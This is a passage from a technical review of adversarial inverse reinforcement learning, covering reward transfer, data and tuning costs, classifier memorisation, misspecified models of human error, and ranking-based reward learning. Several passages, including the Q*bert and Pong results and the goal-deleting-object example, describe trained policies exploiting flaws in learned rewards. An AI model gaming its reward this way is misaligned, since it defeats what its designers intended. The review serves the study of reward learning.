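Learning the reward with PPO and then training on it with SAC did best overall and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. PPO at both stages also beat the other methods in the original maze. Both combinations that learned the reward with SAC did poorly. Zhang and colleagues report learning curves but no table of scores, which rules out an exact comparison with the figures of Fu and colleagues. They also saved the learned reward at six points late in training, five of them random, and all six transferred well in both the maze and the ant. This suggests that getting a usable reward doesn't depend on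 stopping training at a lucky moment.

Weak training in the new environment probably caused part of the earlier failures, since the same PPO-learned reward gave better policies with SAC than with PPO. It can't explain the failures that Gleave and colleagues found, because their training algorithm worked well with three other rewards.

It is also unclear which function Zhang and colleagues transferred. Fu and colleagues keep only g, but the pseudocode for the new recipe sets the transferred reward to the classifier's log-odds, f − log π, which includes the shaping term and the old policy's probabilities. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, their success is not evidence that g had become the true reward.

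The explanation for using PPO and then SAC has also changed. The original paper blamed SAC's entropy bonus, but *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), which shares two authors with it, blames the variance of training. It argues that reusing old steps makes reward learning less stable, while discarding them wastes data once the reward is fixed. It also defends AIRL itself by showing that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy the rank condition. But that condition does not guarantee a recoverable reward, so the theory does not settle the practical question, and the case for PPO followed by SAC rests on the experiments.

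### Why a finished reward can fail to train a new policy

A learned reward can mislead a new policy, because the new policy still makes mistakes that the original policy had stopped making by the end of training. Fu and colleagues therefore kept samples from earlier in training as negative examples. Later work found the same failure in rewards learned by quite different methods.

McKinney and colleagues studied rewards learned from comparisons on Half-Cheetah. In each round, a policy trained on the current reward, a simulated judge compared pairs of 50-step pieces of its behaviour, and the reward was updated to fit the judge's choices. The researchers held the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the policy trained between rounds, from one million to eight million steps in total. More training produced better policies during reward learning, but new policies trained on the resulting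 reward did worse. With eight million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between pieces of good behaviour, and the researchers suspect that the reward therefore guided untrained policies poorly. AIRL might have the same problem, because its classifier has fewer bad steps to learn from as its policy improves.

A 20-by-20 grid made the faulty rewards directly visible. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid, and the true reward favours staying in one half. The policies rarely visited the other half during reward learning, and the network sometimes assigned very high rewards to cells there. On retraining, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward networks removed the failures, since the networks rarely made the same error in the same place. Training length made no clear difference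 in a smaller grid, so the Half-Cheetah result may not be general.

The same remedy helps when the data are demonstrations. In *EvIL* (2024), retraining on the final reward from IRL gave a negative score on the ant, and on three other simulated robots the new policies stopped improving well short of good performance. Averaging several reward networks and resetting the policy during reward learning gave significantly better retrained policies. Resetting presumably helps because the learner makes beginners' mistakes again while the reward can still adapt to them. Training remained slow on some robots, and adding a shaping term, found by an evolutionary search over 300 generations, made it more effective. AIRL, by contrast, separates the shaping from the reward in order to discard it. A new policy may need some shaping to learn efficiently, but that shaping would have to suit the new environment.

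A learned reward can also pass a retraining test and still be wrong. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks by regression on the true reward, which should be easier than learning from demonstrations. In one grid environment, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which it then covers. The network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they removed the block from the image, the output was close to 1, and when they added a second block, it was close to 0 even as the agent reached the first.

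Michaud and colleagues then trained policies on this reward in a grid with two goals, where its outputs were badly wrong, and the policies did almost as well as ones trained on the true reward. The learned reward was still slightly higher when the agent covered a goal. But they point out that if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, the learned reward would lead the agent straight to it. A network trained on a video game relied on the score display, and AIRL's classifier could pick up such cues too.

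### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have used AIRL's rewards to train new policies on a wider range of tasks. In *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), a poker agent trained on AIRL's learned reward played a million tournaments against a standard agent trained only on the game's winnings. It lost an average of 0.69 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). In a simple control task that requires rocking back and forth to reach a goal, the learned reward strongly favoured pushing right, and not pushing was never the highest-scoring action in any state. The paper's own method adds direct supervision from the demonstrations, and its rewards trained new policies at least as well as AIRL's on every control task.

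In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) used 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers through the Canadian Arctic as demonstrations. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells and compared rewards on ships held out of training. These rewards included a linear maximum-entropy reward and a neural reward from a version of AIRL that uses the classifier's log-odds directly, without a separate g.

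Which reward did better depended on the measure. The neural reward predicted the ships' next moves 30% better per decision than the linear reward. A new policy trained on the neural reward also reached more of the held-out destinations (59%). But the routes computed directly from the neural reward were 12 to 14 times too long, while those from the linear reward were 0.77 times the true length and stayed within about 46 kilometres of the real ones. So a reward can predict single moves well and still produce poor routes for whole journeys. Held-out prediction is the only one of these measures that needs no further planning or training, which makes it tempting to report alone.

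In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared learning from demonstrations in one environment with learning from demonstrations in several. Their problems had 20 states and 5 actions, and the rewards could depend on the action, so AIRL's guarantee for state-only rewards did not apply. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments. The table shows each method's worst shortfall from optimal behaviour over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. The ten environments differed from each other about equally in one kind of set and unevenly in the other.

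| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied directly in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL's signal, learned in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Copying the policy worked slightly better than learning a reward from the same single environment. This contradicts the usual argument for IRL, at least when the reward may depend on the action and nothing else constrains it. GAIL did worst, which fits the earlier observation that its discriminator is not a reward. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over ten environments cut the shortfall to about a sixth in the sets where the environments differed evenly, but reduced it much less in the uneven sets.

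Villin and colleagues reduced the shortfall from 19.59 to 12.63 by letting the learner choose the environment for each demonstration, picking the one that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In a separate test with 100 small mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way were as useful as 100 taken from the mazes in turn. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders evenly over the open cells, which shows that none of them has a higher reward than the others.

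## How much data does the method need?

AIRL requires demonstrations from people, many environment steps (trial-and-error actions by the learner), and a search for settings under which training works. Most proposals for reducing these requirements address only one of them.

### Demonstrations

On simulated robots, adversarial methods need few demonstrations. Fu and colleagues gave AIRL and GAIL 50 demonstrations for each robot. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 recorded steps on most of the standard robots. They took these steps from four demonstrations, keeping only every 20th step to make the task harder. With the full trajectories, a policy trained by supervised learning to copy the demonstrations is competitive with GAIL, so the low counts partly reflect how easy these tasks are to imitate.

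The demonstrations in these tests came from a program trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Such a program behaves more consistently than people do, and it can easily produce another thousand demonstrations, whereas people's time is expensive.

### Environment steps

Fu and colleagues used 2,000 steps per policy update for a simple pendulum and 10,000 for the larger robots, but they do not report the number of updates. The closest published total is for GAIL, whose training loop is nearly the same. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL took up to 25 million steps with trust region policy optimisation, which Fu and colleagues also used, and about 10 million with PPO in one comparison.

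Training for 25 million steps takes 2,500 updates of 10,000 steps each. A real arm taking 20 actions per second would need about two weeks of continuous movement, plus the time to put everything back after each attempt. The four full demonstrations contain only about 4,000 steps.

The total is so high because the basic loop discards each step after brief use. Whenever the reward changes, the policy has to change too, and PPO and similar algorithms can estimate how to improve a policy only from steps that policy has just taken. The classifier also needs fresh steps.

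### Tuning

Fu and colleagues chose their settings, such as network sizes and learning rates, by grid search, which means trying combinations from a list. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which settings matter. They wrote one program that covers most variants of GAIL and AIRL, and ran it on ten tasks with 11 demonstrations each, again keeping only every 20th step. Five tasks involve walking or running robots, and the other five use a simulated five-fingered hand to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail.

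The study's first round drew 57 settings at random for each of more than 120,000 agents. The second round dropped the clearly bad values and trained another 250,000 agents with 43 settings still varying. For each value of a setting, the study reports the score that only 5% of agents with that value exceeded. A user can expect roughly this score from the best of 13 random tries, since the chance that all 13 fall below it is 0.95¹³, or about a half. If each try takes 10 million steps, 13 tries take 130 million.

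That estimate also assumes that the user can tell which try was best. Orsini and colleagues scored every agent with the true reward, which the simulator supplies. Someone who needs IRL has no such reward and would have to judge the agents by watching them or by using some indirect measure.

Rescaling the inputs to a standard range, a seemingly minor setting, often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, though it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Starting from a policy trained to copy the demonstrations barely helped, because untrained networks guided the first updates and quickly made the policy worse.

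AIRL can fail completely when its settings don't suit the task. In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran it as one of several baselines on six simulated tasks. It reached the goal in a maze 82% of the time, second only to their own method, but it never succeeded at picking up a block. It scored 8 on a hopping robot, compared with 2,922 for GAIL, and −5 on a walking robot, compared with 1,698 for GAIL.

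The problem with episode endings probably explains the last two failures. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that AIRL's reward is mostly negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the learner's clumsy steps, so a robot gains by falling over and ending the episode. More demonstrations may not fix this problem. In their test with a simulated arm, GAIL's always-positive reward failed even with 600 human demonstrations.

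### How a classifier memorises the demonstrations

A classifier flexible enough to store the exact cup positions from eight demonstrations can output nearly 1 at those positions and nearly 0 everywhere else. The learner's arm will almost never reproduce a stored position to the millimetre, so nearly all of its steps score close to 0, whether the cup passes 1 or 40 centimetres from the demonstrated path. The policy gets no indication of which way to improve.

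Memorising becomes easier as each input contains more numbers. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) applied AIRL to games, where each input was four screen frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The input for a simulated humanoid, one of the more difficult standard robots, has 376. In the plain version of the method, each classifier update used 1,024 steps from the policy and 1,024 from the demonstrations.

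Even a linear classifier on 28,224 pixel values can split 2,048 screens into any two groups, unless some screens are exact linear combinations of others. It could therefore score perfectly by using accidental patterns. Many different sets of weights would do this, because the weights can change in at least 26,176 independent ways without affecting the output on any of the screens. With 376 inputs, the same number of examples can be enough to fix every weight. Describing the state with more inputs therefore leaves many more rewards that fit the same demonstrations.

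### The video-game study

When Tucker and colleagues applied AIRL to Atari games, reinforcement learning with a known score already beat people on 70% of them, but no IRL method had reached human level on any. They used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and eight demonstrations from a policy trained with PPO on the true score.

Games may be hard for reasons besides the number of pixels. Rewards in games often change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. Good players may also dodge an obstacle to the left or right, and a network that gives both directions similar rewards may produce a policy that goes a little way in each and crashes.

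The plain version never did better than random play on Atari games, but it scored some points in Catcher, a simple game in which the player earns +1 for each falling block the paddle touches and −1 for each that reaches the ground. Tucker and colleagues then enlarged the classifier's training set with steps from several earlier rounds of the policy, and kept the scale of the reward steady between updates.

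They also compressed the screens with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a short code and then rebuild the image from it. Ordinary autoencoders tended to lose small objects, because leaving out a ball that covers four pixels, less than 0.1% of the image, hardly changes the average error. Their version assigns every pixel to one of a few types of object, each with its own shade of grey, which suits games that use few colours. It learned from screens collected by random play, so it needed no demonstrations. The reward network received the short code, while the policy received the full image.

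In Catcher, the best versions came close to the demonstrator. Most of the gain came from the larger training set, the compression did not help, and results varied a lot between runs. In Enduro, a racing game, the plain version scored zero, the same as random play. With the larger training set, the policy scored some points, with or without the compression. It learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and its score remained far below the demonstrator's, which was more than 400.

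Tucker and colleagues tested whether the classifier had memorised its training demonstrations by giving it new ones from the same demonstrator. Ideally it should classify half of these steps as the learner's, and a higher share means it has memorised the training set. Larger training sets reduced this error sharply in both games. In Enduro, the compressed version with 1,024 steps did better on this test than the uncompressed version with about 16,000. But the size of the training set affected the policy's score more than the compression did, so memorising cannot fully explain the poor play.

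The later comparisons by Orsini and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues used robots whose state is a short list of measurements, so they don't show whether adversarial methods now work better with images. Learning rewards from images does seem possible. Tucker and colleagues point out that in 2017 Christiano and colleagues learned rewards for Atari games from people's choices between pairs of clips, and matched reinforcement learning on the true score in most games.

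Orsini and colleagues found that a classifier with compact inputs can often avoid memorising the demonstrations. For the four easiest robots, it needed no protection against memorising. On the harder tasks it did, but general methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, worked about as well as methods designed for adversarial training. Classifiers with a single hidden layer did best. Without protection, the classifier worked best when its learning rate was less than a hundredth of the policy's.

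### Demonstrations from people

Orsini and colleagues ran the door and hammer tasks with demonstrations from a trained program and again with demonstrations from people, and the best settings differed. With human demonstrations, the classifier needed more protection against memorising, smaller networks worked better, and it was better to give the classifier only the states. With the program's demonstrations, including the actions usually helped.

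AIRL's reward formula did best with the program's demonstrations, but GAIL's −log(1 − D) did better with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the learner cannot match people exactly. People pause to think, so the most common action in some states is to do nothing. The human demonstrators also stopped when they judged the task done, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps.

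AIRL's signal corresponds to the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the learner spends 10% of its time in states where people spend 0.001% of theirs, these states add 0.1 × log(0.1/0.00001) = 0.92 to the divergence, and this amount grows without limit as the people's share approaches zero. GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds 0.69. A mismatch that the learner cannot avoid may therefore distort AIRL's training much more than GAIL's.

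The comparison covers only two tasks, and some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures. Still, it gives a reason to distrust demonstration counts from experiments where only trained programs gave the demonstrations, including the 50 that Fu and colleagues used. Guided cost learning succeeded on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, but its inputs were well chosen.

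### Reusing old steps

Kostrikov and colleagues propose discriminator-actor-critic, which stores every step the learner takes and trains both the classifier and the policy on random samples from this store. Each time a step is sampled, the latest classifier gives it a new reward. Because of this sampling, the classifier compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. In principle, weighting each step could correct for this, but the weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that the method works well without them.

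Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which reuses old environment steps, needed on average about a tenth as many steps as GAIL when given four demonstrations per task. Orsini and colleagues also found that the three algorithms they tried that reuse old steps all needed far fewer steps than PPO, and that keeping every old step worked best on most tasks.

These results are about imitation and may not carry over to learning rewards. AIRL's discriminator contains π(a|s), the current policy's probability of the action, but old steps come from earlier policies. When Orsini and colleagues added this term to their classifier, performance fell significantly, mainly because the term works badly with soft actor-critic, which reuses old steps. AIRL's shaping term made little difference. Both terms are meant to make the reward recoverable, but the study did not measure reward recovery. The imitation method that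 needs the fewest steps therefore leaves out the part of AIRL that separates the reward from the policy. In transfer tests by Zhang and colleagues, rewards learned with soft actor-critic also did poorly, so saving steps may produce a worse reward.

### Learning across related tasks

When demonstrations are scarce, a learner can share them between tasks. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes PEMIRL, a method that trains on a mixed set of demonstrations of related tasks, such as moving to different goals, without labels for which task each demonstration shows. After training, it infers the reward for a new task of the same kind from one demonstration.

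PEMIRL adds a short list of numbers, m, that represents the task. One network estimates m from a demonstration, and the reward network and the policy both take m as an extra input. The reward network might ignore m, so the training objective includes a term that is larger when the first network can infer m from the behaviour the reward produces.

Yu and colleagues tested their method by giving it one demonstration of an unseen task, changing the dynamics and training a new policy on the learned reward. In a maze with a moved barrier, the new policy scored −9.0, compared with −5.4 for the expert and −29.1 for a policy trained on AIRL's reward. For an ant with disabled front legs, the new policy scored 153, compared with 331 for the expert and −76 for the AIRL policy. The ant result is 46% of the expert's score, close to the 41% that Fu and colleagues got with state-only AIRL on a similar test.

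The AIRL baseline had to learn from all the tasks at once without m, so it learned an average of their rewards. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many demonstrations AIRL would need for a single task. PEMIRL also needs enough related demonstrations beforehand, and new environment steps to train a policy on each inferred reward.

### Doing without the adversarial loop

Some recent methods do not train a classifier and a policy against each other. PIRO (2025) still alternates between updating the reward and the policy, but limits how much each update can change the reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the alternation.

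LFIRL uses the maximum-entropy model, in which the log-probability of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. The value of the state does not depend on the action, so if turning a joint by one more degree raises the log-probability by 0.2, it also raises the Q-value by 0.2. A diffusion model, which generates actions by removing noise in small steps, learns from the demonstrations how steeply the log-probability changes with the action. LFIRL trains a Q-function to have the same slopes and computes the value of each state from it. The reward is then Q(s,a) − γV(s').

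The slopes determine how Q differs between actions in the same state, but not its overall level. LFIRL sets this level by keeping the resulting rewards small on recorded steps and setting Q to zero in states that end the task. Behaviour in one environment does not determine the level, so the method selects one of many rewards that fit.

LFIRL needs no new environment steps, but it needs stored trajectories from a simple policy, which may act at random. The table compares LFIRL with AIRL on five simulated tasks. The correlations are between the learned and true rewards on the same steps.

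| Task | AIRL, hours | LFIRL, hours | AIRL, correlation | LFIRL, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Large maze | 6.88 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Kitchen | 9.55 | 1.87 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a block | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Turning a pen | 4.83 | 1.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The running times include training the diffusion model. The correlations are harder to interpret because, unlike EPIC, they don't account for potential shaping. LFIRL also doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Its performance fell when Chen and colleagues gave it half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because it learns the slopes only near actions that the demonstrator took.

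### What theory predicts

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied how quickly the error falls as the number of demonstrations n grows. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting the error to a tenth took 100 times as many demonstrations. They prove a rate of 1/n, which needs only 10 times as many. When the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward is a weighted sum of d features and n is large, the result is approximately

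D = d / (2n)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learned policy's. With 10 features and 50 demonstrations, D is about 0.1. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in this setting.

The formula gives only the number of demonstrations needed. It assumes that the learner can find the best policy for any reward, which is what AIRL uses its millions of steps for. It also covers only linear rewards with features fixed in advance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave more general rewards, such as neural networks, for future work.

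Copying the policy directly can reach the same rate if its log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d features. Learning a reward therefore needs fewer demonstrations than copying mainly when the reward is simpler than the policy. The cup task probably qualifies, because three features describe what people want, but the right joint movements depend on where everything is.

### States that good performers avoid

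The 1/n rate measures errors in the weights by their effect on the demonstrator's behaviour. An error that hardly changes this behaviour hardly counts.

Demonstrations correct such errors slowly, as the two routes for the cup show. If the route round the laptop has a reward 1 higher than the route over it, people go round 73% of the time, and 50 demonstrations are enough to estimate the difference to within about 0.3 (one standard error). If people go over the laptop once in 10,000 trips, the same accuracy takes about 100,000 demonstrations.

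AIRL gets some information about states the demonstrations never visit from the learner's own mistakes, but this shows only that people avoid those states, not why. Fifty demonstrations might never pass over the laptop, because a spill would ruin it, or over the far corner of the table, because it is out of the way. The classifier could give both places the same low score. If an obstacle later blocks the usual route, the arm should be able to go over the corner but should still avoid the laptop.

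Wan and colleagues handle unfamiliar states by penalising the learner for straying from actions that a model of the demonstrations would generate. This improved results on the block-picking task, but because it keeps the learner near the demonstrated behaviour, it doesn't show which unfamiliar states are harmless. More demonstrations from skilled people would mostly repeat the same routes. To learn about the laptop, the robot needs data from states near it. A person can provide this by, for example, guiding the arm away from the laptop in a feature trace.

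## What happens when the demonstrator makes mistakes?

AIRL assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational for one fixed reward. This model gives every action some probability, so it allows for occasional slips, but it doesn't fit habitual mistakes, which the learner treats as preferences.

Suppose a driver wants only to get to work quickly, and can choose between a road that takes 10 minutes and one that takes 14. If the driver takes the short road nine times out of ten and misses the turn on the tenth, the learner infers that the short road is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more than the long one. Each extra minute therefore lowers the reward by 0.55, which is sensible. Now suppose the driver learned the long road first and still takes it nine times out of ten out of habit. The learner then infers that the long road is worth 2.2 more. If the reward can depend only on travel time, each extra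 minute raises it by 0.55, and a policy trained on this reward would make detours everywhere. If the reward can also depend on the road, and each minute lowers it by 1, the long road gets a bonus of 6.2. A policy trained on that reward would usually stay on the long road until it became more than 6.2 minutes slower than the short one. Observing more trips like these would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

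### Can behaviour alone separate values from errors?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and that contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For a driver who always takes the long road, all of these pairs fit perfectly:

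- The driver wants to save time, but follows habit.
- The driver likes the long road and plans perfectly.
- The driver wants nothing, and takes the long road whatever the reward is.
- The driver hates the long road, but always picks the worst option.

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward. Demonstrations in more environments can remove the ambiguity that comes from shaping, but they do not necessarily show whether a behaviour reflects a preference or a mistake. If the driver takes the short road in a new town, this could be because the habit has not formed yet, or because the driver likes familiar streets and has none there.

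The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, so every pair must contain enough information to produce that behaviour. But a few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into a pair that explains nothing, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than these empty ones.

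A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even determine the sign of the reward, since reversing both the reward and the planner takes hardly any extra code.

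The reward of 1 for whatever the person does resembles the advantage that AIRL learns when g is allowed to depend on the action. In both cases, the most common action scores highest, regardless of why the person takes it.

The claim that any reward fits any behaviour is certain, but only for a learner that assumes nothing about the planner. The simplicity result is less certain. It depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments.

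They still think inference is possible, but the learner needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or how people tend to go wrong. It cannot get these from observation alone. People must have such assumptions too, because they judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Even a weak assumption helps. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the planner that always picks the worst option.

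Other researchers have tried to model the demonstrator's errors in more detail. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human biases caused large errors in the learned reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, which proved difficult.

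A learner could also ask the driver which trip went better. Answering is also behaviour, so the learner still has to assume that the answer reflects what the driver wants, but that seems safer than assuming that the driver's habits reflect it.

### Which wrong assumptions do harm?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this question for a learner with unlimited data in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the plain Boltzmann model from AIRL's maximum-causal-entropy model. Both make better actions more likely, but the plain Boltzmann model calculates an action's value assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, with no entropy bonus.

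A wrong guess about how random the person is does no harm in either model. If the learner assumes β = 1 and the person's β is 2, the learned reward is twice the person's true reward, so it ranks all policies in the same order.

The plain Boltzmann model also works when a person's action probabilities don't follow the exponential formula. If, in every state, the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best ones most often, the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. A driver who takes the short road 60% of the time meets this condition, but the habitual driver doesn't.

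The maximum-causal-entropy model has no such guarantee, because someone who follows it may often choose a worse option that leaves more choices open. Suppose a person can enter a room with one thing to do or a room with ten equally good things to do, and will do one thing and leave. They value each thing in the second room 1 more than the thing in the first and, as in the plain Boltzmann model, enter the second room 73% of the time. If a learner assumes the entropy bonus, it adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the second room's value because that room has ten options. Since the person doesn't choose that room even more often, the learner must conclude that each thing there is worth 1.3 less than the thing in the first room.

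Some older IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, and Skalse and Abate prove that any error in this assumption can make the inferred reward wrong.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they are exact opposites. However close the assumed discount factor is to the person's, the learned reward can be 0.5 away from the true one.

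Because of potential shaping, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward. A person who discounts with γ = 0.9 behaves the same if we add 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) to their reward, where Φ is any function of the state. For a learner that assumes γ = 0.91, this addition equals harmless shaping, 0.91Φ(s') − Φ(s), minus 0.01Φ(s'). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the last term is a penalty of 10 for arriving there. The person behaves the same with or without the addition, so the learner infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward must be wrong in at least one of them.

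This is a worst case that requires very large potentials. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid it. AIRL's state-only reward is one such restriction, provided the person's true reward is state-only. In the earlier three-state example, where A is worth 2 more than B, a state-only learner that assumed γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 would estimate the difference as 2.02.

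The same theorem holds when the demonstrator is wrong about the dynamics. If a driver avoids the short road because they wrongly believe it is closed, the learner infers that the driver dislikes it. AIRL has no model of what the demonstrator believes. It trains its policy in the real environment, so it implicitly assumes that the demonstrator knows how that environment works.

**Discounting that changes over time.** People often seem to discount hyperbolically, which means dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + kt for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership, with k = 1. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising one step later and 30 for enjoying the benefits one step after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1,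 so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home, having paid for a membership they don't use.

A learner that assumes exponential discounting could explain this by inferring that the person enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person discounts in any other way, even a learner that knows how they discount generally cannot infer enough to identify the optimal policy.

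### Keeping every reward that fits

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes no formula for the demonstrator's errors. Its method needs only an upper limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. It keeps the set of rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. If the limit for the habitual driver is 5 minutes, the set includes a reward that counts only travel time, since the driver loses just 4 minutes. It also includes rewards that favour the long road, so the ambiguity remains visible.

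Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 by 20 grids with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy scored below the best possible score under the learned reward. This shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it favours whatever the demonstrators do most often, and only one of the 20 uses any given shortcut. The pattern was similar for a small language model that learned from demonstrators who could each use only one arithmetic tool.

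The method depends on good limits. The set excludes the true reward if ε is too small, and almost nothing if ε is too large. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues treat them as settings to tune. The set also always contains useless rewards, such as a constant one, so they choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be poor. If every demonstrator had the same habit, the chosen reward would favour that habit too.

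### Asking for rankings

People can often recognise a better performance that they can't give themselves. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use this in a method called T-REX. It takes demonstrations that may all be poor, together with a ranking from worst to best, and trains a neural network to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. For each pair, the model's probability that the ranking is right is

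P = exp(R(better)) / (exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse)))

where R is the network's total reward for a trajectory. Training minimises the sum of −log P over the pairs. Say the network has absorbed the driver's habit and gives the long trip a total 2.2 higher than the short one. If the driver looks at both trips and ranks the short one higher, P is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. Once the short trip has a total 2.2 higher, P is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1. A reward that is zero everywhere gives a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so training moves away from it.

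This formula is the Boltzmann model again, now applied to the person's judgments instead of their actions. The learner can learn the reward without taking environment steps or knowing the demonstrator's actions. It uses reinforcement learning only once, to train a policy on the finished reward. That policy can outperform the demonstrations because the reward may keep rising beyond them. For example, if faster runs rank higher, a policy can get a higher reward by running faster than any demonstrator did.

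Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games, taken from policies at different stages of training. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so they trained the network on about 6,000 pairs of short clips (for Enduro they used shortened versions of whole games). They hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen. In one test they ranked the demonstrations by true score. In another they used the majority vote of six Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on each pair of gameplay videos.

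| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 370 |

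With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and with the workers' ranking it did so in five. These results come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate the method's typical performance. The workers' votes agreed with the true ranking on 59% to 88% of pairs, and the lowest agreement was on Enduro, where the policy scored almost nothing. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs being ranked incorrectly.

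High scores didn't always mean the reward was right. In Q\*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, and the policy did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that no demonstration contained. In Pong, the reward favoured long games over winning. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, which requires finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals. When the demonstrations came from human novices, T-REX beat the best of them in three games but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman, which also involve mazes.

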